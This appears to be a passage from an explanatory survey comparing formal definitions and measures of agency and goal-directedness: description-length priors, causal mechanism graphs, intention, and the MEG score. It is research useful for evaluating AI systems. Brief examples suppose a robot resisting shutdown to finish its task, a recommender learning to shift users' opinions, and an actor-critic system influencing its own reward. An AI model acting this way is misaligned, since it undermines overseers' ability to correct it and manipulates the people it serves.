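Orseau and colleagues therefore consider the speed prior, which also penalizes descriptions that take a long time to run. Planning is slow, so this prior penalizes device descriptions that hide an agent's planning inside them. But the agent description isn't penalized for planning time, so almost everything may start to look like an agent. The researchers suggest compensating by, for example, giving a utility function of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. For a 20-bit goal, that reduces the odds of agency by a factor of about a million. There is no argument for choosing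 a factor of 2 in the exponent over 1.5 or 3.

### The thermostat and the go network

Description length explains why Orseau and colleagues classify a falling stone, for example, as a device. Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't.

The thermostat is borderline because describing it as reacting to temperature takes about as many bits as describing it as pursuing an aim. If each description takes 10 bits and they make the same predictions, the posterior probability of agency is 0.5. If the reactive description is two bits shorter, that probability falls to 0.2. Further observation won't change either figure while the predictions match. The predictions would differ if someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, which is the kind of test the causal definition uses.

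AlphaGo's policy network is purely reactive when it plays without search, but Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. The method depends only on behavior, so it doesn't matter that the network does no lookahead.

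This verdict is informal, and I don't think the formulas support it as clearly as the example suggests. They require the observer to know the best move in each position, which is infeasible to compute for go. The verdict also depends on the choice of prior. A program that searches every continuation to the end of the game and picks a winning move is short, so the Solomonoff prior gives this device description of good play a relatively high probability. The speed prior rules it out because the program would take far too long to run. The natural device description is then the weights, which are long.

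### Decisions too small to compress

A negative log-likelihood is also the length of the shortest code for the data under a given hypothesis, so the method in effect compares how much each description compresses the behavior. Kenton and colleagues object that in simple settings there is nothing to compress. If a system makes a single choice between two options, attributing a goal to it cannot shorten the description of its behavior.

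This follows from the formulas. Suppose the mouse in the row of three squares goes right once, toward the cheese, and getting cheese is the only goal under consideration. The agent mixture and the device mixture both give this move a probability of 1/2, so the posterior stays at 0.5.

Repeating the trial doesn't help show whether the mouse is an agent or a device. If the cheese is always on the right and the mouse goes right in all T trials, both mixtures give that sequence of moves a probability of 1/(T + 1), so the posterior stays at 0.5 however large T is.

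Moving the cheese does help. Suppose it is on the left in half the trials and on the right in the other half, and the mouse always finds it. The agent mixture still assigns the mouse's choices a probability of 1/(T + 1), because one goal covers both situations. The device mixture has to learn a separate rule for each side, so it assigns them 1/(T/2 + 1)². The posterior probability of agency is 0.77 after 10 trials, 0.85 after 20 and 0.96 after 100.

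Observing a system in varied situations therefore answers the objection if the system makes the same small choice in many of them, but not if it chooses only once. Even this partial answer depends on how we describe devices. If the list includes the single rule "turn toward the smell of cheese", the device mixture also has only one thing to learn, and the posterior returns to 0.5. The agent description gains probability only when one goal replaces many separate rules, much as Bennett required beliefs and desires to unite events that no single mechanism covers.

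### Systems that succeed by accident

Kenton and colleagues also object that the method is based only on what a system actually does, so it may classify something as an agent because its behavior happens to be optimal. Their example is the rock that blocks a pipe.

Suppose that rocks come in 100 widths, that only one of them blocks the pipe, and that we treat the rock's width as its single output. An observer who considers only the goal of stopping the water gives the blocking width a probability of 1/2 under the agent hypothesis. The observer has no reason to expect any particular width from a device, so the probability under the device hypothesis is 1/100. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the posterior probability that a rock of the blocking width is an agent is 0.98.

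The observer's mistake was partly to pick the goal after seeing where the rock had landed. A more careful observer would include a goal for each of the 100 widths, with equal weights. The agent mixture then also gives the observed landing a probability of 1/100, and the posterior falls from 0.98 to 0.5. This is better, but it still makes the rock as likely to be an agent as not.

Watching for longer doesn't solve this problem, and with the device mixture from the grid experiments it can make it worse. Consider a triangle that always moves right, whatever is around it, in an empty corridor with the red balloon somewhere ahead and the other three behind. After 10 steps, the agent mixture gives its moves a probability of 1/44 and the device mixture 1/286, so the triangle is an agent with probability 0.87. This rises to 0.98 after 30 steps. The device mixture starts with all combinations of moves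 equally likely, so it adapts slowly to a triangle that only moves right. A device mixture that gave more weight to simple fixed rules would avoid this, but the extra steps still wouldn't show that the triangle was indifferent to the balloon.

Varying the situation quickly shows that the apparent pursuit of a goal was an accident. If we put the red balloon behind the triangle and it moves right for another 10 steps, the agent description of all 20 steps takes about 25 nats and the device description about 7.5. Similarly, if we move the rock to a pipe of another width, the rock's width stays the same. When we compare the single goal of stopping the water with a device that keeps whatever width it has, the probability of agency drops from 0.98 to 0.14.

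This answers the objection when circumstances vary enough or the observer can vary them. But the 2018 method doesn't require the observer to look for such variety, and a record of past behavior may not contain any. Kenton and colleagues instead include the change of circumstances in their definition of an agent.

### How much depends on the priors

Some effects of the priors disappear as evidence accumulates. When the observer considers four goals, the magenta trajectory is classified as an agent's, with the agent description ahead by 6.85 nats. With about 3,800 equally likely goals, the lower prior probability of the right goal would cancel that lead, assuming that no other goal explained the route as well. But this reduction is fixed, so a longer trajectory of equally purposeful moves would again be classified as an agent's.

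The choice of which goals and devices to include has more lasting effects. The four goals on the grid were all balloons, so the verdict on the circling triangle means only that it wasn't trying to reach a balloon. A triangle that wanted to patrol its loop would have moved in the same way, and an observer whose list didn't include patrolling could not have discovered that goal, however long the triangle kept circling.

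Simon McGregor, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, has since studied how far behavior can settle the question. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) considers an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer looks for a goal and a set of beliefs about the surroundings that would make this behavior optimal. The paper proves that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, and generally has many. A system has an interpretation that makes its behavior the only optimal one if and only if it is deterministic. A simple thermostat therefore meets this condition, while a system that moves at random does not.

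The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), points out that the 2018 method assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and questions whether the two can be distinguished this way even in principle. The proof shows that having a goal-based description can't be what makes something an agent. But Orseau and colleagues ask which description is better, not whether one exists, so their comparison can still be informative. The result depends on how one measures the length or complexity of descriptions, so their paper's subtitle calls it a relative definition of agency.

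Generating the two classes at random is one way to make them less arbitrary. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds, and propose a measure meant to be easier to compute. They created 10,000 random environments, each with 10 states and four actions. In half of them they computed the best policy for a random set of rewards, and in the other half they picked a policy at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. A policy's score is p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the policy was built for rewards. This ratio corresponds to M_g/M_d. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in one state forever, which was more typical of the random policies. This method avoids choosing goals by hand, but it defines a device as a random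 policy, which leaves out simple non-random devices such as a wall-following rule.

Xu and Rivera also describe a measure by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy that compares lengths directly. For each utility function, it takes the length of the shortest program that would do at least as well as the system by that function, and subtracts the length of the function itself. The system's score is the largest such difference. This score can't exceed the length of the shortest program that behaves as the system does. A rock therefore scores close to zero even if it fits the pipe perfectly, so the measure deals with accidental success in very simple systems. But the mouse also scores close to zero, because a program for finding cheese in one of two squares is very short too.

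## The causal definition: agents as systems that adapt to what their actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximize its profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock in the pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

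The causal definition, unlike a comparison of descriptions, can apply to a single choice if someone can find out how that choice would have changed in other circumstances.

### The mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' version of the mouse example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses to go left or right without seeing where the cheese is. It has a probability p = 0.75 of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

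A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese if it goes right and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips left and the cheese is on the left. If p is the probability that the mouse moves in the direction it chose and q is the probability that the cheese is on the right, its probability of finding the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. In general, the advantage of choosing right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice depends on both the ice and the cheese.

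| p (no slip) | q (cheese on right) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

The ordinary causal graph has one arrow from the mouse's choice D to its position X and another from X to its utility U. This graph would be equally correct for a clockwork mouse that always turns right, which would also find the cheese 70 percent of the time.

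Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a mechanism variable, which fixes how it depends on its causes. For the position, this is the slip probability; for utility, the distribution of the cheese's location; and for the choice, the mouse's decision rule. Arrows can also run between mechanism variables. If an experimenter changes q from 0.9 to 0.1 and a real mouse finds out, it switches from right to left, so an arrow runs from the cheese's distribution to the decision rule. The real mouse also has an arrow from the slip probability to the decision rule, while the clockwork mouse has neither arrow.

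These arrows run from the effects of a choice to the rule behind it, which seems backward but is possible when the choice is repeated. Kenton and colleagues consider a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines. The payout odds affect what it wins in round one, and those winnings affect how it picks in round two. If we leave the results of round one out of the graph and treat the odds as a single variable across rounds, the graph has an arrow from the odds to the picking rule.

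To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter changes the ice or the cheese's usual place in every trial and waits until the mouse's behavior settles. An intervention on an ordinary variable, such as lifting the mouse into the left square after it has chosen, affects only one later trial, and the mouse can't adapt to it.

### Separating goals from means

The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about the ice only because it affects the chance of eating. To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues use what they call a structural mechanism intervention. It sets the mechanism of a variable V to a value m that makes V independent of its parents, the variables with arrows into it:

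Pr(V | parents of V, do(mechanism of V = m)) = Pr(V | do(mechanism of V = m)).

For example, the experimenter could feed the mouse in a random half of the trials, wherever it ended up. Whether the mouse eats would still be a matter of chance, but it would no longer depend on the mouse's position.

A terminal edge is an arrow that marks what a system values for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

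- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when structural interventions cut W off from everything it directly affects. This shows that W matters for its own sake.
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism when structural interventions cut V off from everything it directly affects. This shows that V adapts because of what it brings about.

The arrow from the slip probability to the decision rule isn't terminal, because once the mouse gets fed regardless of its position, it has no reason to care how slippery the floor is. The arrow from the cheese's distribution is terminal, because eating affects nothing else in the graph and so has no effects to cut off. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location.

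### Two algorithms for finding agents

Kenton and colleagues turn these definitions into a procedure that finds agents from the results of interventions. The first algorithm builds the graph:

1. List every ordered pair of variables, including the mechanism variables. The mouse example has six variables and therefore 30 pairs.
2. For each pair, hold all the other variables fixed by intervention and vary the first member of the pair. If this ever changes the distribution of the other member, draw an arrow to it. For the mouse, this produces seven arrows: two between ordinary variables, three from mechanisms to the variables they govern and two into the decision rule.
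3. Check that every ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism variable. If not, stop with an error.
4. Use structural interventions to find out which of the arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

The other algorithm turns this graph into a game graph, which shows who decides what and for what purpose. It labels a variable as a utility if a terminal edge starts at its mechanism, as a decision if a terminal edge ends at its mechanism, and otherwise as chance. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them. For the mouse, the algorithm finds one agent that makes decision D to obtain U, with the position X as a chance variable in between. In a system where X affects Y, Y affects Z and no mechanism responds to any other, it finds no agents.

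### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the game graph exactly if the system meets five assumptions.

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent and includes at least one decision and one utility. This assumption fails if a robot and a human share a utility function, for example because the robot is trying to serve preferences that only the human knows. The algorithms then treat them as a single agent. It also fails if an agent's choice affects its utility only because someone else knows its policy and reacts to it. The algorithms then miss that agent.
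2. Every agent responds optimally to every intervention on a mechanism. The algorithms can miss agents that don't find out about a change or are too easily satisfied to respond. A mouse that is content with any chance of cheese above 20 percent would keep going right wherever the cheese was, because slipping alone gives it a chance of 25 percent. The experimenter would have to remove the ice to see it turn left.
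3. Agents choose between equally good policies in a fixed order. Suppose that the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, and that it happens to switch sides when the cheese moves. The algorithm would then decide that the arrow from the cheese isn't terminal, and would not identify the mouse as an agent.
4. Only decisions have terminal edges running into their mechanisms. If something else did, the algorithms would label it as a decision by mistake.
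5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way. If they could only move q between 0.9 and 0.6, the mouse would never have a reason to turn left, and they would miss it.

The proof uses these assumptions to construct an experiment. For any real decision, the experimenters arrange the mechanisms so that the agent's utility is 1 if it picks one option and 0 if it picks the other. The agent picks the rewarded option and switches when they reverse the rewards, but if they cut the decision off from its effects, it has no reason to switch and doesn't. This pattern defines a terminal edge.

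The assumption that only decisions have such edges is very close to Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure finds agents in their sense, but it gives no independent reason to think that everything that adapts in this way is an agent.

The algorithms can detect an agent even when the theorem's assumptions don't all hold. A mouse that heads for the likelier side only 80 percent of the time doesn't respond optimally, but its probability of choosing each side still changes when the cheese moves, so the arrow still appears. Without the full assumptions, however, the algorithms aren't guaranteed to find every agent and nothing else.

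### Thermostats, trained policies and their makers

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. According to Kenton and colleagues, the thermostat is therefore not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

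The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A frozen policy usually keeps doing what it learned even if its actions start to have different effects, so it is generally not an agent. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them, and that a search for goal-directed behavior should often include this process.

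Including the process that made an object lets us distinguish a plug that someone made for a pipe from a rock that happens to fit. But it also makes the definition so broad that a hammer together with its makers counts as an agent, since they would have made the hammer differently for different nails. This explains where the hammer's purpose comes from, but it gives us very little information about what the hammer will do.

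For AI systems, it matters whether the creation process has ended. If a company never retrains a recommender, the recommender can't respond to changes in how its choices affect people. If the company retrains it every week on users' clicks, each version is fixed but the sequence of versions adapts.

### One agent or two

Actor-critic systems are a common design in reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues analyze a simple version that takes a single action. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor chooses one. The chosen action affects the state of the environment, which determines the actual reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, while the critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is that prediction. For example, if the critic predicts rewards of 2 and 5 for two actions, the actor chooses the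 second. If the actual reward is 4, the actor's utility is 5 and the critic's is −1.

The algorithms find two agents here. The critic would make different predictions if actions affected the environment differently, but the actor would behave the same if the critic were held fixed, because its behavior depends only on the critic's predictions. The two agents' terminal edges start from different utilities and don't connect.

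This matters for safety analysis because neither agent values reward for its own sake: the actor values high predictions and the critic values accurate ones. According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a seemingly reasonable graph, with the critic as the only agent, implies that the system isn't trying to influence the environment or the reward. In practice it tries to influence both. The algorithms show that this graph wrongly leaves out the actor's decision.

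Kenton and colleagues also give a coarser graph that leaves out the critic and both utilities. It contains one agent, which chooses actions to obtain reward. They call this an accurate description of the same system, but *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) notes that they gave no argument for it. The paper proves that every intervention in the coarse graph corresponds to at least one in the detailed graph, and that corresponding interventions lead to the same distribution of outcomes. The number of agents therefore depends on the level of detail in the graph, and an evaluator who looked only at the parts could miss what the whole system pursues.

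But Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under a technical condition, parts whose mechanisms respond to nothing cannot combine into an agent, except in the trivial sense in which anything counts as an agent because it maximizes a constant utility function.

### A recommender that predicts clicks

In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed to keep a recommender from shifting its users' opinions by rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, with the predictions based on a model of each user's original opinions. In the ordinary causal graph of this proposal, the recommended articles affect the user's later opinions, but those opinions don't affect the predicted clicks, so the recommender seems to have nothing to gain from changing them.

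Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the predictions come from. Companies usually fit click-prediction models to data on past users. If alarming articles begin to shift people's views in a way that makes them click more, the data will contain more clicks on alarming articles, the model will predict more clicks for them, and the recommender will learn to show more of them. With mechanism variables, the graph contains a path from how people's opinions respond to articles, through the click predictions, to the recommender's policy.

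The recommender would thus show different articles if articles changed people's opinions differently. Kenton and colleagues propose this kind of adaptation as a test for whether a system pursues an influence or merely happens to have it. If the predictions came from a fixed formula, the path would disappear, but the ordinary graph would look the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust ordinary graphs to reveal a system's incentives only if no mechanism other than a decision rule responds to other mechanisms.

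### Labels, degrees and changes nobody hears about

The method depends on labeling some variables as mechanisms in advance. MacDermott and colleagues object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the definition doesn't determine which variables these are. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse sees where the cheese is and goes toward it. The algorithms find an agent if the cheese's location is labeled a mechanism variable but not if it is labeled an ordinary variable, even though the causal structure is the same.

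Kenton and colleagues' account of repeated trials provides a partial answer, since a mechanism is what stays the same from one trial to the next. But a commenter on their online summary of the paper points out that people can change their policy in response to a single event. For such systems, it is hard to tell an ordinary variable from a mechanism.

The labels also depend on which other variables are in the graph. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, the graph contains a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer and the correctness of its readings. The blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if correctness is left out instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. Each graph makes sense as a description of the designer's work, but anyone who took the labels out of context might think that a thermometer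 makes decisions.

Another difficulty is that the system must be able to learn about the intervention. We can tell a person that an action's consequences have changed, but a mouse needs repeated trials to learn this, and an animal that never learns it will look like a device. Some interventions are also impossible in practice, such as changing how millions of people form opinions. Kenton and colleagues allow thought experiments in such cases, but then the verdict depends on how accurately we guess what the system would do.

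The definition also doesn't distinguish degrees of agency. A system that adapts to one change after a million trials counts as an agent, and so does a person who adapts to almost anything within seconds. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott and colleagues, suggests measuring how fast and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change. A person who feels cold adapts quickly by putting on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur.

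Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with assuming no change, this reduced the error by 95 percent under a voting system that accounts for how strongly people feel, and by 89 percent when the median vote decided. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it increased the error by 9 percent. How well a country can be approximated as an agent therefore depends on the voting rule.

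Jørgensen and colleagues also treat optimal response as one of several possible standards of rationality, and show that a group may count as an agent under one standard but not under another.

### Agency and intention

An agent acts for the sake of only some of the effects of its actions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines which effects an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it if that other action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

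Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will destroy it.

People often have several reasons for an action, none of which is enough by itself. Suppose Alice donates to charity at a cost of 3 units, and gets 2 units each from helping people, looking good and receiving a tax deduction. Donating leaves her 3 units better off. If she were guaranteed one of these benefits without donating, she would get only 2 units by keeping her money, so she would still donate. If she were guaranteed two, she would get 4 units by keeping her money, so she would not donate. Ward and colleagues therefore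 count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would make another action at least as good. Any two of the three benefits form such a set, so Alice intends all three. She also starts to receive the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend this, because the newsletter is worth nothing to her and so belongs to no such set.

This definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and operate the machine. If it resists being switched off so that it can finish, it also intends to stay on, because it would not resist if staying on were guaranteed.

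Intentions depend on what the agent believes, which is hard to observe in an AI system, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version. In this version, a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the system would choose an optimal policy under every intervention and changes its policy only when doing so increases its expected utility.

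Ward and colleagues apply the behavioral version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. A system trained with the coin always at the far end keeps running to the end even when researchers put the coin right in front of it. Getting the coin is therefore not a sufficient reason for its behavior. A system trained with the coin in many places does change its behavior, so it intends to get the coin. Kenton and colleagues generally don't count trained policies like these as agents. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that such systems may not strictly be agents, but think the definition is still useful for them.

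### A frozen language model that reads about a change

A frozen go network receives only a board position, so its input can't show that the player with less territory now wins. A language model's prompt can describe such a change. Suppose a model books flights by pressing one of two buttons, and its prompt states that someone has swapped them. If the model now presses the other button, it isn't obvious whether its policy has changed.

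Abel and colleagues point out that any fixed policy can be called adaptive, if every change in its output counts as adapting, or non-adaptive, because it always responds to the same input with the same action. A frozen language model is non-adaptive in the second sense, since its rule for turning text into text stays the same. It still adapts in the first sense when it starts following a different rule for pressing buttons.

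Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the mouse supports the broader sense. A mouse may also have a fixed way of learning from past trials, but they count how it chooses in this task as its policy. By the same standard, a frozen language model that responds appropriately to information about its actions would be an agent with respect to the changes it can learn about. This is an inference from the definition, and Kenton and colleagues do not state it themselves.

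Later work by some of the same researchers points in this direction. According to Ward and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 arguably comes close to a system that picks a good policy for every intervention, since it adapts to changes described in its prompt. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's ranking of creatures by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last and highest group.

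The test is not very demanding, however. A thermostat with an extra sensor that reversed its switch whenever the heater began to cool the room would also pass, at least for that one change. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) is more inclined to attribute agency to systems that adapt robustly in many environments and toward coherent goals. He warns that language models may also adapt to irrelevant features of a prompt.

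Ward and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 show that such adaptation can be hard to interpret. When a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help. In another test, researchers instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It kept trying if the user said "apple", but stopped once the user said "banana".

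In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the behavioral definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed to GPT-4 what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. An intervention should change only one thing, but a sentence in a prompt can change both what a model believes and what it is trying to do.

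The definition of a terminal edge suggests another check for the model with the two buttons. We could tell it that neither button is connected to anything and see whether swapping them still changes which one it presses. If it does, the model is probably responding to the wording and not to what the buttons do. In an action loop, the model might not need to be told about a swap, because it could see from the results that it had canceled a flight instead of booking one.

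## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: scoring behavior against a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues replace the causal definition's yes-or-no answer with a score based on Dennett's criterion of predictive usefulness. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores a policy against a utility function by how much better we can predict the policy's choices if we assume it pursues that utility function than if we guess at random.

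### What a goal predicts

Systems pursue their goals with varying skill, so MacDermott and colleagues ask what behavior to expect at each level of success possible in the situation, measuring success by expected utility.

Many policies can reach the same level. A mouse that finds the cheese in 80 percent of trials might go toward it 80 percent of the time on either side, or every time it is on the left and only 60 percent of the time it is on the right. The second policy treats left and right differently for reasons unrelated to wanting cheese. To avoid such extra assumptions, MEG uses the most random policy that reaches the given level, as measured by entropy. (A policy's entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the action it takes.) Here that is the policy that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time on either side.

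For a single decision, the most random policies all have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

where s is what the system observes, d is an option, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best option more and more reliably.

In this model, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas the ε-greedy model of Orseau and colleagues makes all mistakes equally likely. Suppose a chess player has three moves: the best one, worth 1, one that misses a combination, worth 0.5, and one that gives away the queen, worth −3. With β = 2, the player finds the best move 73 percent of the time, misses the combination 27 percent of the time and gives away the queen about once in 4,000 such choices. An ε-greedy player who found the best move as often would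 make each of the two mistakes 13 percent of the time.

### The score

MEG is the predictive success of the best of these policies, minus that of a uniform guess:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/A) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, A is the number of options at each decision, and E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior.

The mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and the utilities are +1 and −1. The model assigns a move toward the cheese probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when e^2β = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a uniform guess. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the best fit comes from letting β go to infinity. The log-probability then approaches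 0, so MEG is 0.69 nats.

When a system makes several decisions in a row, the value of an action depends on what the system will do later. MacDermott and colleagues work backward from the last step, using

Q_t(s, a) = E[ U_t + (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q_t+1(s′, a′)) ],

where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the next actions a′. The policy then chooses actions in proportion to exp(β × Q). For large β, the logarithm is close to the value of the best next action. For smaller β, it also gives credit for having several good actions to choose from.

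To find the best β, the algorithm compares the real system's average utility with the model's. It raises β if the real system's average is higher, lowers β if it is lower, and stops when the two are equal. The search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one.

For a known utility function, the score therefore depends on the policy only through the average utility it obtains. The mouse that always succeeds on the left and often fails on the right also gets 0.19. MEG measures how hard it would be to reach a policy's level of success without regard to the goal.

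### Four proved properties

Multiplying a utility function by a constant other than zero, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the score. Under a simpler method that fixed β at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the log-probability of a perfect mouse's moves from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse's behavior hadn't changed.

The constant β can be negative, so a policy that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets 0.69, with β at minus infinity. This makes sense if MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. A student who gets all 50 questions wrong on a true-or-false exam almost certainly knows the answers. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this can put a negative sign on the scores of policies that do worse than random.

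The score ranges from 0, which a uniformly random policy gets, to the sum of ln A over all decisions. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare. A system that picks the better of two options 60 percent of the time scores only 0.02 per decision, but over 100 decisions it scores 2.0, about three times the score of a perfect mouse that chooses once.

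A system scores 0 for a utility function whose value it cannot affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy with that expected utility is the uniform one, which predicts the system's behavior no better than a uniform guess. For example, a barometer scores 0 for the goal of making it rain, however closely its needle follows the weather, because the needle has no effect on the weather.

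The last result, on pseudo-terminal goals, is that if a system's decisions can affect a later variable T only through an earlier variable S, the system's score for S is at least as high as its score for T. The proof replaces any utility function on T with an equivalent one on S. Suppose a mouse in the left square gets cheese with probability 0.9 and a mouse in the right square with probability 0.1. A utility of 1 for cheese then gives every policy the same expected utility as a utility of 0.9 for being on the left and 0.1 for being on the right. A system directed toward something next week must therefore also appear directed toward something tomorrow, so evaluators don't have to look arbitrarily far ahead. The drawback is that MEG can't tell means from ends in such cases. Terminal edges in the causal definition are designed to make that distinction.

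### When nobody knows the goal

An evaluator may suspect that a recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to this case by taking the highest score over a class of utility functions, which can include every utility function on some chosen target variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets cheese, there are effectively only three utility functions to try, corresponding to the mouse wanting cheese, wanting to avoid it and not caring.

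The score depends heavily on the choice of target variables. When the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, a mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 for getting cheese but 0 for its own position, because it goes left half the time and right half the time. A robot that fetches whichever ball its user names may show no preference for any ball, and its goal is detectable only if the target variables include the instruction.

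The researchers tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the system an extra square up. The system gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-goal version, a small neural network represented the possible utility functions over squares.

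In one experiment, policies took a random action with probability ε. Their MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.20 at ε = 0.5 and 0.003 at ε = 0.7. When the goal was treated as unknown, the scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10. Both versions fall toward zero as behavior becomes random, but the score for the true reward is already surprisingly low when only one action in ten is random. This is probably because these policies make disastrous mistakes next to the cliff as often as harmless ones elsewhere, which greatly reduces their average reward. A much more random policy that took care near the cliff could do equally well.

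In the other experiment, all the policies were optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies succeed. The score does fall up to three goal squares, but it rises slightly at four. The unknown-goal score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. It therefore looks like a policy whose goal is to reach only those squares, which is harder to achieve.

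With one goal square, the unknown-goal score is lower than the score for the true reward. It should be at least as high, because it is a maximum over many utility functions, including the true reward. The neural network evidently didn't find the best utility function. The algorithm guarantees only a lower bound, so a low score may just mean that the search failed.

### Limits the researchers acknowledge

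MEG depends heavily on which variables are included. If a system pursues something those variables don't capture, its score may be misleadingly low. Describing the same outcome in finer or coarser detail can also change the score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warn that a system may have goals even when the variables provide no evidence of them.

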